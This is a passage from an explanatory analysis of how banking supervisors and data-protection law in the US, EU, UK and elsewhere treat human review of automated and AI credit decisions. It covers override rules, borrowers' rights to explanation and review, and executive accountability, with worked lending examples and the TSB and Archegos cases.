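The same language model could fall into three of these tiers. Summarising the hotel's accounts for the officer's memo resembles a Tier 3 use, recommending the €200,000 loan is Tier 2, and approving the loan within seconds is Tier 1. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (where the system comes from). Steptoe notes that changing an agent's authority may alter its risk considerably even when the underlying model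 stays the same.

The examples don't fit the features perfectly. Tier 2 includes AI-assisted underwriting and mentions a human on the loop, but in most underwriting an officer approves the loan before the bank pays out, so she is in the loop. The OCC presumably ranks the use as high because a recommendation can strongly influence the decision even when a person signs.

Tier 3 may also understate the influence of a summary. If the language model omits the cancelled contract, an officer who relies on the summary makes the same mistake as one who follows a bad recommendation, and has less reason to suspect an error. The tiers are illustrations, though, and the OCC wants examiners to adapt them to each bank.

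The OCC expects more than a named reviewer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the reviewer may need expertise, information, enough capacity, and the authority to reject, change, pause or stop an action. Approving cases in high volume can undermine the review. An officer with less than five minutes per case, as at the lender that suspended its model for all 1,000 daily applications, would probably lack capacity even if she had the expertise, information and authority.

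The OCC also considers what a system is allowed to do. Before deployment, a bank may document the system's purpose, the data it can use, the actions it can take, and when a person must review a case or suspend the system. Crowell & Moring note that an examiner may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the bank permits an agent to approve term loans, but the agent grants the hotel a sensible credit line instead. The hotel may well repay it, but nobody with authority accepted that kind of risk. A validity range is a similar limit, but on where the bank trusts an estimate rather than on what the software may do.

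The OCC suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Its ideas for fallback go further than SR 26-2. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and keep its critical business running. Greenberg Traurig mentions kill switches, limits on how fast an agent can act, and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit.

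These controls address the risk that an agent can stay online but keep making bad loans, which ordinary plans for computer failures don't cover. A test of the fallback should also account for the limited number of officers.

### How much force does the framework have?

The OCC says that the framework creates no requirements and that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners can still use the framework to decide what to ask, and they may examine a bank more closely if it can't answer.

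Examiners can make a bank correct a problem by issuing a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). Crowell & Moring explain that, under standards the OCC and FDIC brought into effect on 2 November 2026, examiners can issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. If an examiner finds that officers approve a language model's recommendations within seconds, she can raise the weakness with the bank, but she can issue an MRA only if the practice broke a law or, for example, affected enough lending to put the bank's finances at material risk.

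The National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) describes a framework for state examiners that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released in September. It includes an optional worksheet for rating individual uses of AI, and each state agency decides how much of the framework to adopt. Like the OCC's framework, it adds no legal requirements.

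### The EU's rules on ratings

The Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) determines how much capital EU banks must hold, and it binds them directly. Articles 172 and 174 concern banks that calculate capital from their own ratings, which requires permission. The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, explains in its guide to internal models how it applies the CRR's conditions when it grants permission. A bank that neglects the rules on human judgement therefore risks not being allowed to use its model to calculate capital.

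Under Article 174, a bank that uses a statistical model to assign borrowers or loans to grades must add human judgement and oversight to review the assignments and make sure that staff use the model appropriately. The review must aim to find and limit errors caused by the model's weaknesses. Staff must consider all relevant information that the model did not, and the bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results. The bank must also regularly monitor the model's performance and stability, review its specification and compare its output with outcomes.

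All of this concerns the grade, not the decision to lend. Article 174 would not prevent an officer from reviewing the hotel's PD, agreeing with it and letting software approve the €200,000 loan.

The article also does not specify how many cases a person must review. Banks assign each consumer loan to a grade or pool as part of approval, and having a person review every one would defeat the purpose of automation. Checking samples and unusual cases looks like the practical way to comply, though a bank would have to persuade its supervisor that this finds the model's errors.

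Under Article 172, a bank must document when staff may override the model's inputs or outputs and who may approve these overrides. It must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the affected loans performed, including the results of each person's overrides.

The last requirement is sensible but hard to carry out with few cases. Suppose an officer moves 40 companies from a grade with a PD of 6% to one with a PD of 3%. The bank should expect 1.2 defaults in a year if she is right about all of them, and 2.4 if she is wrong. The chance of seeing at most one default is 66% if she is right and 30% if she is wrong, so a single good year is weak evidence of her judgement. The bank has to pool several years, or compare officers who override for the same reasons.

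The EBA's guidelines on estimating PD and LGD, in the passage reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), allow judgement in three places. Staff may apply it to qualitative inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, override the other inputs, or override the final grade. The bank should set clear criteria for qualitative inputs so that two officers give similar companies similar marks.

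The EBA also wants each model to have a maximum override rate. It wants banks to limit how far an override can lower a risk estimate, but not how far it can raise one. This asymmetry makes sense for a supervisor worried about banks having too little capital, but it doesn't protect the hotel if an officer lowers its rating for a poor reason, because her override makes the bank safer on paper.

Banks should compare how well the model predicts before and after staff override its output. If the overrides make the predictions significantly worse, the bank should correct how staff use them, according to the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*. In SR 11-7, the US agencies treat overrides that improve the results as a reason to change the model.

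A change in override policy can also make a PD wrong. The EBA has confirmed, in an answer to a question about the rules, that banks should take overrides into account when they calibrate PDs. Suppose the model puts 1,000 companies in one grade, and officers move 100 of them to a worse grade. Twelve of those 100 default, as do 18 of the 900 that remain. The grade's default rate after overrides is 2%, and the bank uses that as the grade's PD. If the bank then abolishes overrides but keeps the PD, all 1,000 companies will have a PD of 2%, although 30 of them, or 3%, can be expected to default. A population stability index calculated on the model's scores would be zero, because neither the borrowers nor the model has changed.

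### Automated lending in the EU

Articles 172 and 174 do not apply to a bank that calculates its capital from fixed regulatory weights, even if software approves all its consumer loans. The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, which have applied to new loans since June 2021, fill much of this gap. As with other EBA guidelines, supervisors and banks must make every effort to comply, and a national supervisor that does not intend to comply must explain why.

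The EBA expects a bank that uses automated models for credit decisions to understand their methods, data, assumptions and limitations. The bank should prevent bias, check the quality of the output regularly and keep inputs and outputs traceable. Its normal process for credit decisions should also include model overrides, escalation procedures, expert judgement and quantitative limits. The €100,000 ceiling on what software could approve alone in the earlier example would be one such limit.

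These guidelines address loan approval more directly than the CRR does, because they cover the lending decision as well as the grade. But a bank could meet them with software that approves most applications, provided that the software has limits and there is a working process for referring applications to an officer. Data-protection law and the EU AI Act, which protect the borrower rather than the bank's solvency, determine whether an applicant can insist on a referral.

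### The Basel standard, the UK, Canada and Singapore

Both the CRR's articles and many national rules follow the Basel Committee's standard for banks that use their own ratings. The standard binds a bank only where national law or regulation adopts it. It requires these banks to set out when officers may override a rating, how far and with whose approval. For model-based ratings, they must also track the performance of overrides separately and monitor cases in which someone excluded a variable or altered an input. If banks didn't monitor inputs, an officer who wanted a better grade for the hotel could adjust its turnover instead of overriding the grade.

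In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued its statement SS1/23 on model risk management in 2023. Since May 2024, it has applied to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It sets expectations rather than legal rules, but unlike the US agencies in SR 26-2, the PRA has not promised to refrain from criticizing banks that don't follow it.

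An earlier version, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principle for banks* (2022), had already set out an approach to failing models. A bank would set in advance the largest deviation from expected performance it would tolerate. If a model exceeded that limit, the bank would apply controls such as alternative models, closer review and more frequent monitoring, and would recalibrate or redevelop the model. Any exception letting staff use a model outside the normal rules had to be temporary and have senior management's support.

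Of these texts, the PRA's comes closest to a reversion ladder, with triggers, responses and a route for escalation. But it lets each bank choose the triggers and use an alternative model as the fallback, so the bank need not hand any case to an officer.

Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI and, unlike SR 26-2, does not exclude generative AI. Under E-23, an institution rates the risk of each model and applies controls in proportion to that risk. It can consider the model's autonomy when deciding the rating.

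The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Under the proposal, a financial institution would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it, then apply controls in proportion, including human oversight. Like the OCC, the authority would let the bank decide where a person has to approve a loan.

### Should supervisors prescribe human approval?

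The main argument for leaving the design to banks is that a uniform rule would be wasteful. Automatically approving a €20,000 loan on the hotel's terms to a company with a PD of 2% has an expected profit of €232. If the better officer from the earlier example reviews the loan at a cost of €150, the expected profit falls to €123. A bank that had to pay for such reviews on every small loan might charge borrowers more, or cut each review to a few seconds, which would put a signature on every file without improving decisions.

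Rules also become outdated quickly. A law written for scorecards might require an officer to approve each score, but that would not control an agent that gathers the documents, chooses the figures and presents the officer with a finished case. In SR 26-2, the US agencies make the related point that similar models may present different risks at different banks.

Without a penalty, however, banks have reasons not to follow the principles. Analysing overrides costs money this year, while the losses from not analysing them may come years later or, because of selective labels, never appear in the records. A bank whose competitors skip the analysis has a reason to skip it too. And the bank's owners do not bear the whole loss if it fails, because the deposit insurer may have to pay part of it. These are ordinary reasons to supervise banks, and supervisors weaken their response by promising not to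 criticise banks that don't follow the principles.

An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes SR 26-2 on this point. It asks whether a bank could name, without first making a phone call, the individual accountable for the performance of each AI agent in its critical processes. Naming a committee or department would not count.

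That demand is compatible with automatic lending. A supervisor could require a named person to approve the cut-off, the largest loan that software can make alone and the conditions for switching the software off, while still letting software approve the loans. The EU's rules on overrides already work roughly this way, since they leave the number of overrides to the bank but require a reason and a name for each. An examiner can check whether those records exist and what happened to the loans, but would find it much harder to check whether an officer had thought about a file before signing it.

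This seems the better kind of rule for small routine loans, but it does not settle the argument for large ones. Reviewing the hotel's €200,000 loan is worth far more than it costs, so a bank with good officers would do it without being told. A legal requirement would change practice only at banks that do not review such loans now. Some of these banks are careless and would benefit. Others may have found that their officers add nothing to the model, and for them each required review would only add a delay that costs €150.

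## When does a borrower have a right to a human decision or an explanation?

In the EU and the UK, applicants who are refused a loan by software can usually insist that a person reconsider the decision. US federal law gives them no such right, but it requires the lender to tell them its specific reasons. A bank that meets its supervisor's requirements may still have to give a refused applicant a review.

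The EU and UK rights belong only to natural persons, meaning human beings, so the hotel company cannot use them. Suppose a nurse applies for a personal loan of €15,000. The bank's model gives her a PD of 7%, above the 5% cut-off, and the bank refuses. Her right to a human decision or an explanation depends on where she lives and on what an officer did between the score and the refusal.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

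The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The leading case on lending is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. A decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has given explicit consent.

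A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions has to provide the same safeguards. For most borrowers, then, Article 22 works as a right to human review after a refusal. If an exception applies, the software can turn the nurse down on its own, provided that somebody will reconsider her case when she asks.

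### How a score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the German court that heard her appeal asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

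The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The word is broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically from personal data, which is what the GDPR calls profiling.
3. According to the German court, a consumer with an insufficient score is refused a bank loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affects her significantly.
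4. When a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She could not get it from the lender either, because the lender generally does not have it.

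As a result, the agency itself needs one of the three exceptions. The German court doubted that the agency had one, because German law regulated the use of such scores but not how they were produced.

The third step depends on a factual finding about lenders, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The same score could therefore count as a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it, but only as information at a bank that does not. An agency has to know how its customers use its scores before it can tell which law applies to its own work.

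### The officer who nearly always follows the score

The test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and a legal commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what that means in practice. The Court gave no percentage. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the bank declined 2,425 of the 2,500 who scored below 190, or 97%. If an agency had supplied those scores, a court could well find that they determined the outcome. Between 190 and 210, the bank declined only 40%, so the officers' judgement clearly mattered in that range. If everyone up to 210 counts as a low scorer, the refusal rate is 81%, and it is much less certain that a court would find that the scores determined the outcome.

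A high rate of agreement does not prove that the officer relied on the score. If she reads each borrower's bank statements before she looks at the score, she may still agree with it in most cases because most cases are clear. The legal test concerns what caused the refusal. Agreement of 97% is a reason to check whether her review is real, and the bank will need better evidence of that than her signature.

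SCHUFA concerned a credit agency and a separate lender. A bank that uses its own model both makes the decision and holds the logic behind it, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. The more natural question is whether the bank's refusal rested solely on the model. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, token human involvement does not count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. An officer who signs the nurse's refusal after two minutes without opening the file would fail that test.

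One could also argue from the Court's broad meaning of "decision" that a lender makes a decision when it produces an in-house score that plays a determining role, even if a conscientious officer reviews the score afterwards. The SCHUFA ruling does not settle this.

A bank in this position can have staff properly review every low-scoring application, or it can accept that its low-score refusals are automated, make sure an exception covers them and offer the safeguards. At 40 minutes each, reviewing all 2,500 low scorers takes about 1,670 hours. Under the second option, reviews take about 81 hours if one in twenty of the 2,425 refused applicants asks for one. But that saving depends partly on applicants not knowing they can ask, and those who do ask may not be the ones the model misjudged.

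### What the explanation has to contain

A right to contest a refusal is of little use to someone who does not know why they were refused. The CJEU addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. The company that carried out the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

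An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

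Such an explanation could work like this for the nurse. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.01 to the log-odds of default for each percentage point of her credit card limits that she uses, and 0.4 for each missed payment in the past year. She uses 90% of her limits and has two missed payments on record.

| Change in her data | PD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | Refuse |
| Uses 54% of her limits | Just under 5.0% | Approve |
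| One missed payment, not two | 4.8% | Approve |

Either change would have reversed the refusal. Knowing about her card balances tells her how to qualify next time, but if one of the missed payments is an error, she has grounds to contest the decision now. An explanation that mentioned only her balances would be true but would leave out the fact she needs most. Since the Court's main reason for the right is to let people contest decisions, the bank should report every input that could have changed the result on its own.

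If a lender objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant sees. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

This right to an explanation applies only when the decision is solely automated. If an officer really reconsidered the nurse's file, she can still ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected, but the bank does not have to give her this explanation of the model's logic, so she could learn less about the refusal than if it had been automatic.

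The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive closes much of that gap for consumer loans, though not for mortgages. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, so applicants keep their rights even when an officer takes part. The nurse can ask for a clear explanation, give her point of view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. She has no right to have a person make the first decision, and the review may end in another refusal.

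### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except for systems used to detect financial fraud. This category does not cover lending to companies, so it excludes the hotel's PD model. It would cover a system that scores a self-employed hotelier who borrows in her own name, because she is a natural person. The Act applies only to AI systems, and it is not fully settled whether a plain logistic regression is one.

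Three of its articles matter most here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, which develops the system | A design that lets people understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses it (here, the lender) | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; use according to the instructions; monitoring and logs; telling applicants that the system is in use |
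| 86 | The deployer | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. None of these articles requires an officer to approve each loan. Article 14 makes it possible for someone to overrule the system, and Article 26 requires the lender to appoint people who can do so. The lender still decides how many cases those people review.

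Article 86 covers decisions that a lender bases on the system's output, and unlike Article 22 it does not require them to be solely automated. The nurse could use it after the two-minute review or an automatic refusal, if she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already give her the same right. After the new directive takes effect, Article 86 will probably matter more for mortgages than for her personal loan.

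Explaining a system's role is harder for a lender that did not build all of it. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on tools that screen job applicants. A company that builds such a tool on another firm's general-purpose model must meet the high-risk requirements but may lack the technical information to show that it does. The employer that uses the tool may then struggle to oversee it. A lender whose credit system includes someone else's language model would have the same difficulty but would still have to answer the nurse.

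### The changes of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reports that the amendments took effect in July and postponed the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two articles, so a lawyer could argue that it applies already. But Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, which applies only from December 2027.

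If a system is already in use before the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank might therefore keep an old model longer than it should. Recalibrating the model's default probabilities would probably not count as a significant change, but replacing a regression with a language model surely would.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes them as a move away from the general ban on exclusively automated decisions. The proposal would let a bank use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A refused applicant could no longer argue, as they can now, that automation was not "necessary" because the bank employs loan officers.

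The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary lists GDPR amendments on subjects such as scientific research and data breaches, but none to Article 22.

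That is some evidence that the existing text will remain, although the European Parliament could still support the Commission. Negotiations begin only after Parliament's members agree on their position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions agree on a law, the current Article 22 applies.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

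The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A UK bank may now generally let software make significant decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions that the EU still requires, but strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

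In return, the bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In an ordinary loan case, these safeguards are close to the EU's. The nurse can no longer argue that the bank should not have automated the decision, but she still has the right to have a person reconsider it.

The Act deals directly with the officer who nearly always follows the score. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The two-minute review would very probably not count as meaningful involvement, so the nurse would have the safeguards. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

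UK courts may take account of SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria but need not follow them, because the CJEU decided both after the UK left the EU. A UK applicant therefore has a weaker claim against a credit agency whose score a lender follows, unless a UK court adopts the same reasoning.

### Reasons without a human decision-maker in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

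Neither the Act nor the regulation requires a person to make or review the decision. Regulation B recognises both scoring systems and judgement, and under the official commentary the reasons given must come from whichever one produced the refusal. If the bank refused the nurse because her score was too low, the reasons must be factors that the model scored. If an officer refused her because her hospital is closing, the letter must give that reason, even if the screen also listed her card balances. The bank would find that reason in the sign-off record.

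The Act also covers companies. If the hotel's annual revenue is above $1 million, the lender must tell it about a refusal within a reasonable time and give written reasons if the hotel asks for them within 60 days. Smaller businesses have rights closer to a consumer's. On this point the US rules are broader than Article 22, which gives the hotel no rights.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot just tick the nearest item on the sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would be too general.

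In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, and lenders now have less reason to expect it to enforce its past interpretations strictly. But the duty to give specific reasons never depended on the Bureau's circulars, which do not have the force of law. That duty comes from the Act, which only Congress can change, and from section 1002.9 of Regulation B. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B would not change the rule on notices. It would remove liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, and would narrow other rules on discrimination.

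### The settlement with Earnest Operations

States can enforce their own laws when federal agencies lose interest. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models in underwriting. No court tested the allegations, and the settlement binds only Earnest, but it shows what one state regards as unlawful.

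The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for discriminatory effects. One model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status. The state also objected to the reasons Earnest gave applicants for refusing them.

The allegation most relevant to human sign-off is that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. Suppose underwriters approved 80% of one group and 60% of another, although both groups would have repaid equally often. A model trained to predict their decisions would reproduce the 20-percentage-point gap across future applications. Having the same underwriters review its refusals would not help, because the refusals would match their own habits.

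Earnest agreed to adopt written policies, fair-lending tests and controls for its models, and to report to the state on its compliance. Neither the model nor the underwriters' discretion counted as a safeguard in itself. This fits the US rules, under which the legality of a refusal depends on its reasons and effects, not on whether a person made it.

### One refusal under three sets of rules

The nurse's rights vary with what happened after the model gave her a PD of 7%:

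| Rule | Software refuses alone | Officer signs after two minutes | Officer reassesses the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bank needs an exception; she can get human intervention and an explanation | Very probably the same | Probably does not apply to the bank's own model |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and review | Explanation and review | Explanation and review |
| UK Act | Human intervention and the other safeguards | Very probably the same | Does not apply |
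| US Act and Regulation B | Specific reasons | Specific reasons | Specific reasons, including the officer's own |

If the 7% came from a credit agency and the bank nearly always follows such scores, the agency may itself have made an automated decision under SCHUFA. In the EU, the nurse could then demand an explanation from the agency, even if the bank's officer worked carefully.

Now suppose one of the two missed payments was recorded by mistake. In the EU she can have the record corrected and ask the bank to review the refusal. With one missed payment her PD is 4.8%, so the model would now recommend approval. In the UK she can do the same if the refusal was solely automated. If an officer had meaningfully reassessed her file, she could have the record corrected but could not use the new Act to make the bank review the refusal.

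In the United States the letter would tell her that missed payments were a reason. If that information came from a credit agency's report, federal law also requires the lender to name the agency and tell her that she can dispute the error. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require the lender to reopen the decision, so she may have to apply again.

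## Who answers when an accepted risk goes wrong?

When a loan goes bad, the officer may have to answer for the case, the model's owner for the model's fitness and the senior manager for the controls around both. The bank answers to customers, supervisors and courts for its staff, software and suppliers.

A default alone doesn't show that any of them failed. If an officer approves 100 loans, each with an accurate PD of 3%, the chance that at least one defaults is 95%. Punishing her for every default would teach her to decline good borrowers. The bank has to judge her by what she knew and could have done at the time, and the main use of the sign-off record is to help it do that.

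Suppose the hotel defaults and the bank loses €80,000. The investigation might find any of the following:

| Finding | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The officer knew about the cancelled contract and approved the full amount without giving a reason | The officer |
| Hotels with a PD of 3% had been defaulting at 6% for a year, and nobody had corrected the model | The model's owner |
| Officers had five minutes per case and could not read the accounts | The senior manager |
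| The bank had charged the hotel more interest than the contract allowed | The bank, whoever made the error |

More than one finding can be true of the same loan. An inaccurate PD does not excuse an officer who ignored the cancelled contract, and the bank has to refund the overcharged interest even if no employee was careless.

### Senior managers and "reasonable steps"

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, requires firms to allocate a set of prescribed responsibilities to senior managers, according to the Bank of England. Each senior manager needs the regulators' approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do serious harm, and the bank must check their fitness every year. A credit officer with high approval limits may need certification but is rarely a senior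 manager.

If the bank breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulators can act against him personally, but they have to show that he did not take the steps someone in his position could reasonably have been expected to take. What counts as reasonable depends on the size of the risk, what he knew or should have known, and how much he could do about it. For a senior manager in charge of credit risk, the steps would probably include giving officers enough time, checking the people he delegates to and acting on reports of drift.

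In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to make the regime lighter. Banks would get more time to replace a senior manager who leaves suddenly and could report changes in responsibilities less often. The Treasury also proposed to take the certification rules out of legislation so that the regulators could design a simpler version. Senior managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps.

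Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024. It also requires named executives to take reasonable steps, and the law's examples include safeguards against inappropriate delegation and procedures for finding and fixing problems. It differs mainly in its penalties. Above a minimum amount, banks must hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for four years, and they must cut it if the executive fails in their duties. Regulators can disqualify executives, but can fine them only if they were involved in the bank's own breach.

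The United States has no direct equivalent. Supervisors can fine bankers or ban them from the industry for breaking the law, engaging in unsafe practices or breaching their duties. In 2020, for example, the OCC announced that the former chief executive of Wells Fargo would pay $17.5 million over the bank's sales practices. But no general rule requires banks to record in advance which executive is responsible for what, so investigators may have to work this out after the loss.

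### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The clearest precedent for holding an individual responsible for bought-in technology involves a bank's computer system rather than a credit model. In April 2018 the UK bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new platform. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the disruption reached all 550 branches. In its *Final Notice* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer at the time, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

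SABIS, part of the same Spanish banking group as TSB, had built the platform with subcontractors. About two weeks before the move, it sent TSB a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the subcontractors had attached caveats to their own assurances. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) described the assurances as, to some extent, "statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements of fact. Abarca nevertheless confirmed in a single paragraph that TSB could rely on the letter, which the board never saw.

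The PRA found that he had relied too heavily on the letter and had not checked whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' claims critically. He had also not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with smaller launches. But he had played a key part in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017. The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job, a standard that allows for honest mistakes.

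Much of this reasoning would apply to a senior manager who buys a credit model. A table comparing predicted and actual defaults on 2,000 Spanish hotel loans is evidence, while a supplier's letter saying that it expects the model to work well for Spanish hotels is only an expectation. The manager would also have to reassess the model if it did badly on the first few hundred loans, and it would not help him that the supplier belonged to the same group.

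The precedent has limits. Abarca broke a conduct rule by failing to ensure that TSB followed the PRA's rules on outsourcing, and his written responsibilities included the relationship with SABIS. But buying a score might not count as outsourcing. It's also harder to prove that a PD model has failed, since a bank can lose money in a recession even with a good one. And because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The case is also little help in judging an officer who uses the model, because she did not choose the supplier.

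### Models the officer cannot inspect

Suppose the hotel's PD of 3% comes from a supplier that keeps its formula secret. The officer can check the turnover figure and look for facts the model lacked, such as the cancelled contract, but she cannot tell whether the formula gives too little weight to debt. She therefore does not answer for that fault unless she had some other reason to doubt the PD.

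The bank therefore needs its own owner for a bought model, with authority to stop its use. He can test it without seeing the formula:

- He compares the PDs with the defaults on the bank's own loans.
- He sends the same 200 old applications to the supplier every month. If the PDs change and the supplier has not announced a new version, he asks why.
- He changes one input at a time, such as debt, and checks that the PD moves in a sensible direction.

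These tests won't find every fault, especially in unusual cases, but they give him more to go on than the supplier's word.

A contract with the supplier rarely solves the problem, because the supplier may limit its liability. If the true PD is 6% on 1,000 loans like the hotel's, the bank should expect 30 more defaults than the model predicted, at a cost of €2.4 million. If the contract caps damages at one year's fee of €50,000, the supplier covers about 2% of that loss. The senior manager who agrees to use a closed model on those terms has accepted a risk himself, and the bank should record that decision under his name.

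### Archegos: what the models showed

Whereas the assurances at TSB were too optimistic, staff at Credit Suisse had months of warnings in 2020 and 2021 about Archegos, the firm that invested Bill Hwang's fortune. The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for the bank's board after more than 80 interviews.

Archegos used total return swaps, in which it received any gain on a share and paid for any fall without owning the share. The bank bought the shares to cover what it would owe Archegos if the price rose. If the price fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank would bear the loss, so it held collateral called initial margin.

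In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the margin on these swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Archegos was then using swaps mainly to bet on falling prices, and these bets partly offset the shares it held through another part of the bank. In 2020 it switched to betting on rising prices, but the low margin stayed. The margin was also a fixed sum, so if the shares behind a $100 million swap doubled in value, it would still be $7.5 million, or 3.75% of their new value. A 20% fall before the bank could sell would then cost $40 million.

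The bank had two main limits for Archegos. One was on potential future exposure (PFE), at 95% confidence, and the other on the exposure in a stress test. A committee of senior staff that reviewed risky clients saw these month-end figures in its papers:

| Month | PFE (limit $20 million) | Largest stress-test exposure (limit $250 million) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | $395 million | $921 million |
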